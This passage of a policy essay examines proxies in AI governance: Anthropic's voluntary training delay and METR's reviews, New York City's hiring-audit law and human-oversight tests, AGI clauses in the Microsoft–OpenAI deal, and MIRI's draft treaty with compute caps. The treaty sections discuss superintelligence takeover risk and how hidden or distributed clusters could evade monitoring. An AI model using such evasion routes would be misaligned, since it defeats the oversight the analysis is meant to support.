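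Anthropic has since slowed down anyway. In late November 2026 it postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects, according to *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models. Chief executive Dario Amodei said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Eleven days earlier, on the day the company's shares began trading, he had promised to take "as long as is necessary" over training and deployment, according to *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). The delay may do more for safety than many thresholds have. But it is voluntary, so Anthropic can end it when it chooses, and the company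 now has shareholders who may want it to.

The most serious objection to these policies is that the developer writes the test, runs it and grades it. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated member of staff decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. Its policy requires a full outside review only if a report omits important information and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated research threshold. If the company wrongly decides that a model does not cross that threshold, it has no duty to let an outsider check, although a trust that oversees the company can ask for a review.

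Anthropic voluntarily sought outside review from METR. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR objected in particular to an employee survey, whose sample size and framing it considered poor evidence about risk. Anthropic had conceded in February that ruling out that the threshold had been reached required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

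The second review, in November, was more thorough but harder for anyone else to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes the review harder to verify, but argued that the details would show other developers how to go faster (full reply in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). METR takes no payment for its work, but AI companies give it access to their models (Scripps News, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR depends on that access, which a company can withdraw.

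When he announced the delay in November, Amodei also called for laws that would require independent testing and let regulators block a model's training, internal use or release. Regulators would have to work with the same uncertain tests and vague words, but they would not be selling the model.

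## New York City's hiring law: a selection ratio and a test of human involvement

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few AI rules old enough for researchers to have measured compliance. It concerns software that screens job applicants, such as programs that rank CVs or score recorded interviews. The law is meant to make hiring fair, and it relies on two proxies. The first is an impact ratio, which employers must publish and which compares how often a tool selects people from different groups. The second is how much weight a tool's output carries compared with human judgement, which determines whether the law covers the tool.

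New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* forbids employers to use such a tool unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results on its website. Employers must also give applicants who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, so a year of it could in principle cost an employer more than $500,000. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

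### The ratio and the missing pass mark

The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group. If a tool selects 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women,

impact ratio for women = 0.40 / 0.60 = 0.67.

For tools that score people instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires 23 ratios in a full audit: one for each of the two sexes, seven categories of race and ethnicity, and 14 combinations of sex and race.

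The calculation comes from 1978 federal guidelines on how employers select staff. Under their four-fifths rule, federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a group, whether intentionally or not. The women's ratio of 0.67 is below that threshold. But the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal workplace discrimination law, calls the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and a low ratio is only the start of an inquiry. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* explains that under New York State law, for example, an employer can defend the practice as job-related and necessary for the business, unless a less discriminatory alternative would do. The state wrote adverse-impact claims into its statute in December 2025, eight months after President Trump told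 federal agencies to give such claims low priority.

Local Law 144 uses the same ratio but omits the 0.8 threshold. In its FAQ, the city tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". A tool with a ratio of 0.3 is therefore as lawful under the law as one with a ratio of 1, provided the employer publishes the figure. Other discrimination laws still apply, and a published ratio could help a rejected applicant sue.

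Without a pass mark, employers have less reason to adjust a tool until it just clears 0.8, and applicants and civil rights groups can draw their own conclusions from the figures. But leaving out the pass mark helps only if the ratio is informative and employers publish it.

### What a good ratio can hide

A ratio near 1 does not show that a tool picks people who can do the job, because a tool that scored applicants at random would also have a ratio near 1. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find from the law's first 16 months. In some of them, a random number generator had produced the applicants' scores, so the results gave no information about the tool. The rule allows invented "test data" when there are too few real applicants for a sound analysis.

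The ratio also covers only people who applied. The law leaves out tools that search a bank of CVs or invite people to apply, so an employer would not have to audit software that approached nine men for every woman.

An employer can use this gap to improve its ratio without hiring more fairly. The tool that selected 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women had a ratio of 0.67. Suppose that the next year, recruiters discourage the women they expect the tool to reject, so only 67 women apply, and the tool again selects 40. Women's selection rate is now about 60 per cent, and the ratio rises to almost 1. The tool has selected no more women than before, and 33 women have lost the chance to compete.

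For scoring tools, the impact ratio compares the share of each group that scores above the median, so it can miss disparities among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, women's chance of an interview is a quarter of men's. Employers choose their own cut-offs, and the audit doesn't have to use them.

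In a small group, a single selection can also change the ratio substantially. In the rule's worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The 0.79 is the only ratio below 0.8 in the example, but the auditor could lawfully omit it, because the rule allows this for any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. The summary must still give the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

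The categories come from a federal form on which companies report the race and sex of their staff, so the audit ignores disability and age. A tool that penalized applicants for gaps in employment could reject many people who had been ill without changing any of the 23 ratios. Federal law forbids discrimination based on disability and age, including by automated tools, as Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) points out.

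Missing data may matter more than any of this. In 83 per cent of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, some applicants' race or sex was unknown. To see how much difference this could make, they calculated the highest and lowest rates that were possible for each group. If a tool selected s of a group's a known applicants, and x applicants are unknown,

s / (a + x) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (s + x) / (a + x).

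A group's selection rate is lowest if every unknown applicant belongs to the group and the tool rejected them all, and highest if they all belong to it and the tool selected them all. In the rule's example, the tool selected 170 of 390 Black applicants, for a ratio of 0.84, and 250 applicants had an unknown race or sex. The true selection rate could be anywhere from 27 to 66 per cent, and the ratio from 0.51 to 1.27. By this method, 70 per cent of the ratios in the real audits could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that the unknown applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the unknown applicants were distributed like the known ones, that share fell to 28 per cent.

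The auditor and the employer have a lot of freedom in choosing the data. They may limit it to certain years or regions if they explain why, so they could pick a flattering period. They may also pool data from several employers who hire for different jobs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data in an employer's audit came from that employer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules largely let the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

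Some companies nevertheless presented the results as showing that their tools were unbiased. One vendor claimed that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

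### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to tools that employers use "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The city council did not define "substantially". Under the department's rule, a tool meets the definition only if the employer does one of the following:

- relies on the tool's output alone
- gives the output more weight than any other criterion
- uses the output to overrule a conclusion reached in some other way, including by a person.

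The department's first draft, from September 2022, also covered output used to "modify" such a conclusion. The department dropped that word after a round of public comments. Groves and colleagues studied the comments and found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. But the department widened the part of the definition that sets which kinds of software count as AI or statistical modelling.

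The second condition is easy to avoid. An employer could give a CV-scoring program 30 per cent of the weight, a video-interview program 30 per cent and a recruiter's opinion 40 per cent. Software would then account for 60 per cent of the decision, but neither program would need an audit because neither outweighs the recruiter. Official weights can also mislead. If a tool counts for 40 per cent and an interview for 60, but the interviewers give almost everyone seven out of ten, the tool decides nearly every case.

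Other places have drawn the line differently. The table is based on *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) and, for New Jersey, Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace*.

| Place | Which tools count | The employer with two programs | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City | Output outweighs every other criterion, is the only one, or overrules the rest | Not covered | Yearly bias audit, publication, notice |
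| Connecticut, from October 2027 | Output is a "substantial factor" that materially influences the decision | Arguable | Notice |
| New Jersey | Tool automates "all or part" of a human decision | Covered | Ordinary discrimination law |
| Illinois, from January 2026 | Any AI used in the employment decisions the law lists | Covered | No discriminatory effect; notice |

The best defence of New York's narrow definition is that the places with the widest definitions don't require audits. Telling applicants about a minor tool costs an employer little, while a yearly independent audit of every such tool would cost a lot. The more serious weakness is that employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the definition. If they decide it doesn't, they don't have to tell anyone or explain why. They also have a reason to decide that way, since publishing an audit exposes them to scrutiny and may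 give a plaintiff evidence.

### Counting the audits

*NYC AI Audit Law*, by Fleischer-Black, reported an early search that found audit results for only five companies. For a much larger search in their 2024 study, *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, and record whether they could find an audit and a notice about the use of automated tools. The students found audits from 18 employers (fewer than 5 per cent) and notices from 13.

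Wright and colleagues explain why nobody can tell whether this is mass disobedience. An employer without an audit on its website may be breaking the law. It may also use no such software, or have decided that a person's opinion outweighs the software's output. Or it may have posted the audit somewhere the students did not find it, since employers put the documents in many different places. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit is compatible with both obeying the law and breaking it. Requiring employers to declare whether they use a covered tool would have made a missing audit easier to interpret.

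Later evidence has not removed the doubt. By November 2024, Gerchick and colleagues had spent hundreds of hours searching and found 116 audits, posted by 31 organisations. The audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use applicant-tracking software, though not all such software scores people. Of 25 audit reports from 2023, only 13 were followed by another in 2024, but an employer that stopped using its tool would not have needed a new one.

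Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that the law led some employers to avoid the tools, even though the city was not enforcing it. Whether this made hiring fairer depends on how their recruiters choose people. The law requires no ratios for decisions that people make without these tools.

The audits that did appear may also be a favourable sample, because employers with worse results have more to gain from deciding that the law doesn't apply to them. In the audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96 per cent of the 386 impact ratios exceeded 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 per cent of the audits in their sample. The two findings are compatible, since a single audit can contain 23 ratios.

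Faults are easier to see where an audit exists. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date when the employer began using the tool in 86 per cent of cases, although the law requires employers to publish it. More than half of the audits contained an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate, as the rule's definition requires. Auditors had therefore interpreted even this simple formula in different ways.

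### The Comptroller's audit and what followed

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported in December 2025 that the city's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 was ineffective. The department relied mainly on complaints and received very few. 75 per cent of the test calls that the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The helpline advised one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Their firm conducts bias audits.

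A better helpline would solve only part of the problem, because applicants who receive no notice seldom know that software rejected them and so see no reason to complain.

The department had also checked the audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff checked the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving issues such as the auditor's independence and the data. All 32 came from published lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review could have found employers that wrongly posted nothing.

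The department agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technology office and monitor whether employers renew their audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one has complained about. It cited limited resources and said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. The second reason is weak, because the law produces hardly any evidence about employers that post nothing.

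WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists will help the department build cases. In October 2026, the department and two other city agencies warned that relying on an algorithm does not excuse anyone for breaking the law, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026).

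None of this changes which tools need an audit. The 2023 rule still appears to be in force, and the City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) only requires a study of how such tools affect the city's own employees. It is unclear whether the city has fined anyone under Local Law 144.

### Human involvement as a proxy for accountability

Local Law 144 treats a strong human role in a hiring decision as a reason not to regulate the tool. This assumes that someone who gives the software limited weight will notice its mistakes and answer for the decision. The law therefore uses human involvement as a proxy for accountability. European law also relies on human involvement, sometimes as grounds for an exemption and sometimes as a required safeguard.

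The exemption is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The article gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, such as when the person has given explicit consent. Read literally, "solely" would let a bank escape the rule by having an employee click "approve". European data protection authorities have responded in guidance that a token gesture is not enough, and that the person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it.

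In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. Because this test depends on the software's actual influence, it would probably cover a tool that officially counts for 40 per cent of a decision but in practice determines nearly every outcome. New York's test may miss such a tool.

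Article 14 of the EU AI Act makes human involvement a safeguard. Once it applies, providers of high-risk systems, including many hiring tools, will have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Employers that use such systems will have to choose overseers with the necessary training and authority. But the Act sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch.

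Ben Green's 2022 review, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Green argued that the policies can even do harm, because an agency can justify a faulty algorithm by pointing to the person who supervises it. That person may also take the blame for an error she had little chance of catching.

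### When people catch the errors

An experiment on hiring supports Green's pessimism. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, asked 528 people to choose among candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates. When the simulated AI favoured one race, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. A person made every choice, so an employer with the same arrangement could easily have concluded that Local Law 144 did not cover its tool.

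Expertise makes people less likely to follow wrong AI suggestions, but does not fully prevent it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and 46 per cent.

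The best contrary evidence comes from a real workplace. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer calls about suspected child abuse see a risk score when they decide which reports to investigate. A technical fault made the system show some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Staff also had information from the caller and official records, so they didn't have to judge the score by itself.

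Catching errors is only half of a reviewer's job, because she can also overturn correct decisions. If a tool is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of its errors but spoils a share w of its correct decisions, then

error rate after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

The table assumes a reviewer who corrects half of the errors and spoils 5 per cent of the correct decisions.

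| Tool's error rate | Error rate after review |
|---|---|
| 30 per cent | 18.5 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 9.5 per cent |
| 2 per cent | 5.9 per cent |

The same reviewer is valuable with a bad tool, nearly useless with a decent one and harmful with a very good one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found something similar in an analysis of 106 experiments. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but the combination tended to do better where people alone outperformed the AI.

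There are reasons to involve a person besides improving average accuracy. A tool that is right 98 per cent of the time may make most of its mistakes about one kind of applicant, such as people with a speech impairment, and a recruiter who can recognise those cases may be worth having even if they add some errors elsewhere. Rejected applicants also need someone who can hear an objection and change the result. Both are good reasons for an oversight duty, but they support an appeal to someone with the full file more than a recruiter's glance at every score.

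The reviewer also needs time and the power to disagree. In October 2026, New York City proposed that companies using automated customer service must give people a way to reach a human. Adam Levitin, a law professor at Georgetown, doubts that this will help if staff have to follow a script or lack the authority to fix the problem, according to National Law Review's *New York City Proposes Sweeping Rules for Automated Customer Service Systems*. Similarly, a recruiter who must process 300 applications in a morning has little time to assess each one.

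Green would require a government agency to show evidence that its proposed oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and would give the public a chance to review and reject the plan. That process would be too slow for every employer that buys a CV scanner. But an employer could run a simpler version of the test by adding some applications with deliberately wrong scores to the pile and counting how many its recruiters correct.

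## AGI and superintelligence as triggers in contracts, accords and treaty drafts

A contract's terms may change when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and a treaty may forbid anyone to build a superintelligence. AGI usually means a system that matches people at most mental work, and superintelligence means one that far exceeds them. There is no accepted test for either yet, and people still argued about whether GPT-6 Astra was AGI after it scored 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. Drafters therefore have to leave the term open to interpretation or attach a number to it.

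### Profit as a definition of AGI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, and their agreement came to include an "AGI clause", under which Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built AGI. OpenAI presented the clause as a way to keep AGI out of commercial hands. The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) gives the definition of AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". With billions of dollars at stake, the two companies could have argued for years over what counted as "most" work and whether a system outperformed people at it.

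In December 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that under a 2023 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft, OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could generate the maximum total profit owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

The $100 billion profit threshold made some sense as a commercial term, because Microsoft would keep its access until the technology could repay its investors. But it can be wrong in both directions as a measure of capability. A company that sold an ordinary chatbot to 500 million people at $20 a month would take in $120 billion a year. If it kept a fifth of that, its total profit would pass $100 billion in a little over four years, even if the chatbot never improved.

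A system that outperformed people at most jobs might earn very little. If three competitors had equally good systems, they might cut prices until none of them made much money. If a powerful system were too dangerous to sell, a company might also keep it in its laboratory and earn nothing from it.

The reported definition also concerned what the systems *could* earn, so the companies' accounts would not have settled whether the systems met it. Someone would have had to forecast sales, and OpenAI had a reason to forecast high and Microsoft to forecast low.

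In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. This was an improvement because it took the decision away from two interested parties, but the companies did not publish a test for the panel to apply. Less now depended on the decision, since Microsoft's rights to models and products would run to 2032 even if AGI came first. The panel's verdict could still end OpenAI's revenue payments and Microsoft's access to confidential research methods. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI by itself before any declaration, its models would be subject to another familiar proxy, compute thresholds.

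On 27 April 2026, six months after agreeing to the panel, the companies dropped the AGI clause altogether. Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 however far the technology advances, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and OpenAI pays it a capped share of revenue until 2030. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) adds that OpenAI has no formal duty to announce AGI if it achieves it. A person familiar with Microsoft's position said, in a report carried by The Irish Times, "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty."

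The new terms rely on dates, which anyone can check, so they work much better for dividing money between OpenAI and Microsoft. They do nothing to prevent the commercial sale of AGI, and if OpenAI builds it in 2029, Microsoft can sell it.

### A letter, a statement and an accord

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be verifiable but did not specify how to measure power. OpenAI had released GPT-4 eight days earlier without disclosing its size or training compute, so other laboratories could not compare their planned systems with it on either measure.

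The 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems "more powerful than GPT-4" could have meant systems with more compute or more ability, and the two measures can give opposite results. Epoch AI later estimated that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3 took about a sixth of that, yet it rivalled models that had long since overtaken GPT-4. DeepSeek could have trained V3 under a pause based on compute but not under one based on ability, though it could not have been sure that the ability-based pause applied until it had trained the model.

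The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which governments would lift only once scientists broadly agreed that developers would do the work safely and keep the result under control, and the public strongly supported going ahead. Tens of thousands of people signed it, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

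Surveys could show whether the conditions for lifting the ban had been met, once someone set the required percentages. It is harder to say what would violate the ban, because laboratories improve their models step by step and the statement does not specify when ordinary AI research becomes the development of superintelligence. If a violation depends on intent, a company that advertises superintelligence as its goal is already in breach, while a competitor doing identical work could avoid the ban by describing its goal more modestly.

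Judging either text as a statute would be unfair, because a petition is meant to gather people behind an aim, and many signatories would have disagreed about any particular number. The difficulty starts when a government wants to turn the petition into law.

Superintelligence does not trigger anything in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and executives from six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord is subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*. Its commitments are for "every company that is training and deploying frontier models", in the text quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company is to monitor its models for dangers such as cyberattacks, have an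 internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor and put a board committee in charge.

The provisions that The Western Journal quotes do not define a frontier model. This matters little for the signatories, since each has committed itself by name, but it would matter for a company that had not signed and wanted to know whether it was expected to do the same. A laboratory that trained a leading model only for internal use could also argue that it was not "deploying" anything in the usual sense.

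It is just as unclear what would count as a failure. Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains that the accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or test method. The companies are to work out standards among themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the bargain as "police yourselves". The accord says it may make sense to turn the steps into law later, but a legislature would need the definition that the accord lacks.

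The same day, the president made the vocabulary more confusing by ordering federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as far as the law permits, in the executive order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (The White House, 2026). Trump had complained that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

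The order gives "superintelligence" the existing statutory definition of AI, as quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. It includes email spam filters, which have existed for decades, so a treaty using this definition to prohibit the development of superintelligence would also prohibit the development of spam filters.

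The order changes the words agencies use but not which technologies federal law covers, as Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* points out, so the immediate harm is small. It also required the president's science adviser to propose a statutory definition within 60 days, by 28 November, but it is unclear whether he did. If Congress adopts a broad definition, American negotiators will mean something quite different by "superintelligence" than the people who want to ban it.

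### A treaty draft with numbers

Scher and his co-authors work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone. Under their draft agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence, possibly for decades.

The draft defines artificial superintelligence as any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Nobody could safely test for that, so the draft also presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond the draft's limits without authorisation is trying to create superintelligence. An inspector then has to establish only what the developer did with their chips. Scher and colleagues would rather regulate capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained, and they call computing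 resources "an available proxy".

| Activity | Limit | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training a new model | 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report; approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site; approved techniques only |
| Training a new model | Below 10^22 FLOP | No oversight |
| Further training of a model older than the agreement | Above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |
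| Keeping AI chips together or linked | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared and monitored facility |
| Research that advances general AI or weakens verification | No number | Restricted |

The draft's prohibition begins at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold and a hundredth of the American states'. It would stop developers who exceed that limit, whereas the EU asks those above its threshold for safety work. DeepSeek-V3, R1 and Kimi K2 all exceeded 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 such models by mid-2025.

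People could keep using those models but could not change them much. By the earlier estimate for R1, the stages after V3's main training run took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the draft's limit for further training. Under that limit, DeepSeek could not have turned V3 into R1 the way it did.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. If 16 of them run at half that speed in practice, their combined rate is

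16 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.5 ≈ 1.6 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

At that rate, sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP, where training requires approval, and two years to reach 10^24, where it is prohibited. Somebody with an unmonitored set of chips could therefore reach the first threshold quickly, but not the second. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. Unlike the American rule on rented chips, the draft counts a cluster's memory as well as its speed.

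### Why the cap would have to fall

Better training methods would steadily weaken a fixed cap, as they weaken the EU's threshold. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would match one that needs 10^26 today. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, and at sixtyfold the same change would take less than 14 months.

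To keep the same level of ability out of reach, the coalition would have to keep lowering both the cap and the limit on unmonitored chips. At the threefold rate, a limit of 16 H100s would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two and about 0.6 after three. Inspectors would then need to watch individual chips, and eventually people's home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this would be possible and do not think it would be right.

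The proposal would restrict AI research itself, though it describes this as "normally a bad idea". One reason is slow improvement in AI methods. Another is the risk of sudden jumps, such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which by one estimate cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2. An entirely different approach to AI might need so little compute that no cap would cover it.

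Under the draft, governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence to check that nobody was doing forbidden work. Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Research on safe, specialised uses such as self-driving cars could continue.

At this point the draft returns to open terms. Its compute cap can be precise only because a much vaguer rule protects it. An inspector can count operations, but has to use judgement to decide whether a more efficient way to train speech recognition would also help somebody build a more capable general model.

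The draft makes the numbers easier to change than those in the state laws. The head of its technical body could tighten a limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the coalition's Executive Council approved it. The United States and China would each have a veto there, so either country could bring back a cap that had become too high by refusing to agree. Officials debating the limit could at least use evidence from the monitored range, which would show how much ability developers were getting from a given amount of compute.

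### Erring on the strict side

This draft deliberately covers harmless cases, whereas most of the proxies in the earlier sections catch them by mistake. A new DNA model on the scale of Evo 2 would exceed the cap and need an exemption, even though nobody expects such a model to become superintelligent. The draft allows exemptions for activities such as medical technology and safety testing, but officials would have to grant them.

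Scher and colleagues set the compute cap below the level at which they expect danger, to allow for better methods and their own mistakes. They do not claim to know how much compute a dangerous model needs. They also cite precedents for strict numerical limits: the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose limits forced the signatories to scrap dozens of large warships, and the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

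The case for erring this way can be put as a simple comparison. Let p be the probability that allowing a certain range of training runs leads to a catastrophe, H the harm it would do, and B the benefit that a ban would forgo. The ban is worth having if

p × H > B, or equivalently p > B / H.

If the catastrophe would be 10,000 times as bad as losing the benefit, a probability above 1 in 10,000 is enough for the risk to outweigh the benefit. Extinction is permanent, whereas a new medicine delayed by 20 years still arrives, although some people will have died waiting for it.

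The comparison is sound, but it does not determine where to set the cap. With a large enough H, the same reasoning would justify a cap of 10^22 or 10^20 FLOP. Scher and colleagues say that many experts put the chance of extinction from future AI at around 10 per cent, but that figure covers AI development as a whole. Here, p is the added danger from runs just above 10^24 FLOP, and nobody has a good estimate of it.

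The comparison is also harder to use if a ban could itself do irreversible harm. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse the power to monitor data centres and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. That is plausible if superintelligence is near and somebody manages to control it. Readers who think superintelligence is distant will give more weight to the surveillance, which would begin straight away.

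Barnett, who is also at MIRI and helped write the draft, offers a better reason for acting before the danger is proven. Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. The parameters of the top open models fit into about a terabyte, which is easy to copy, and no government could convince another that it had deleted every copy. A treaty that took effect only after somebody had demonstrated a dangerous model would be too late to contain that model by limiting training. This argument supports a cap with some margin even for people who put the chance of extinction well below 10 per cent.

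### Whether anyone could enforce it

The draft depends on American leadership, which the United States is not offering. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will does not exist and suggest starting with smaller steps, such as transparency measures.

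The technical obstacles would remain even if the politics changed. Ansari finds that the hardware checks a treaty needs most are the least developed. He cites an estimate that chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough were in use. He thinks the chips need not be tamper-proof as long as tampering leaves evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use.

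The draft would initially rely on inspectors and cameras in data centres, and would have chips switched off where those were not enough. That avoids waiting for new hardware but makes the agreement more intrusive. Governments may refuse to let foreign inspectors into military data centres, as Barnett warns, and a rival could then never be sure what was going on inside.

Small clusters would be the hardest to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could easily locate data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents, and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find, but the draft sets its limit at 16. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the 10^24 cap in about 12 days. The median estimate of the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 is more than 100 times that many.

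However, a model that breaks the cap is not necessarily dangerous. If a dangerous model needed 10^26 FLOP, the hidden cluster would take more than three years to train it, and inspectors, informers and spies would have that long to find the cluster. The strict cap therefore makes up for some of the weakness in detection, but only while training methods don't improve. After two more years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, the same cluster could train an equivalent model in about four months.

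Developers might also spread one training run across many sites, each below the limit. The draft restricts memory and the speed of connections between machines to make that impractical. Barnett suggests that if it became practical anyway, governments could lower the permitted cluster size or ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though both measures would make monitoring more intrusive and a competent adversary might hide the traffic.

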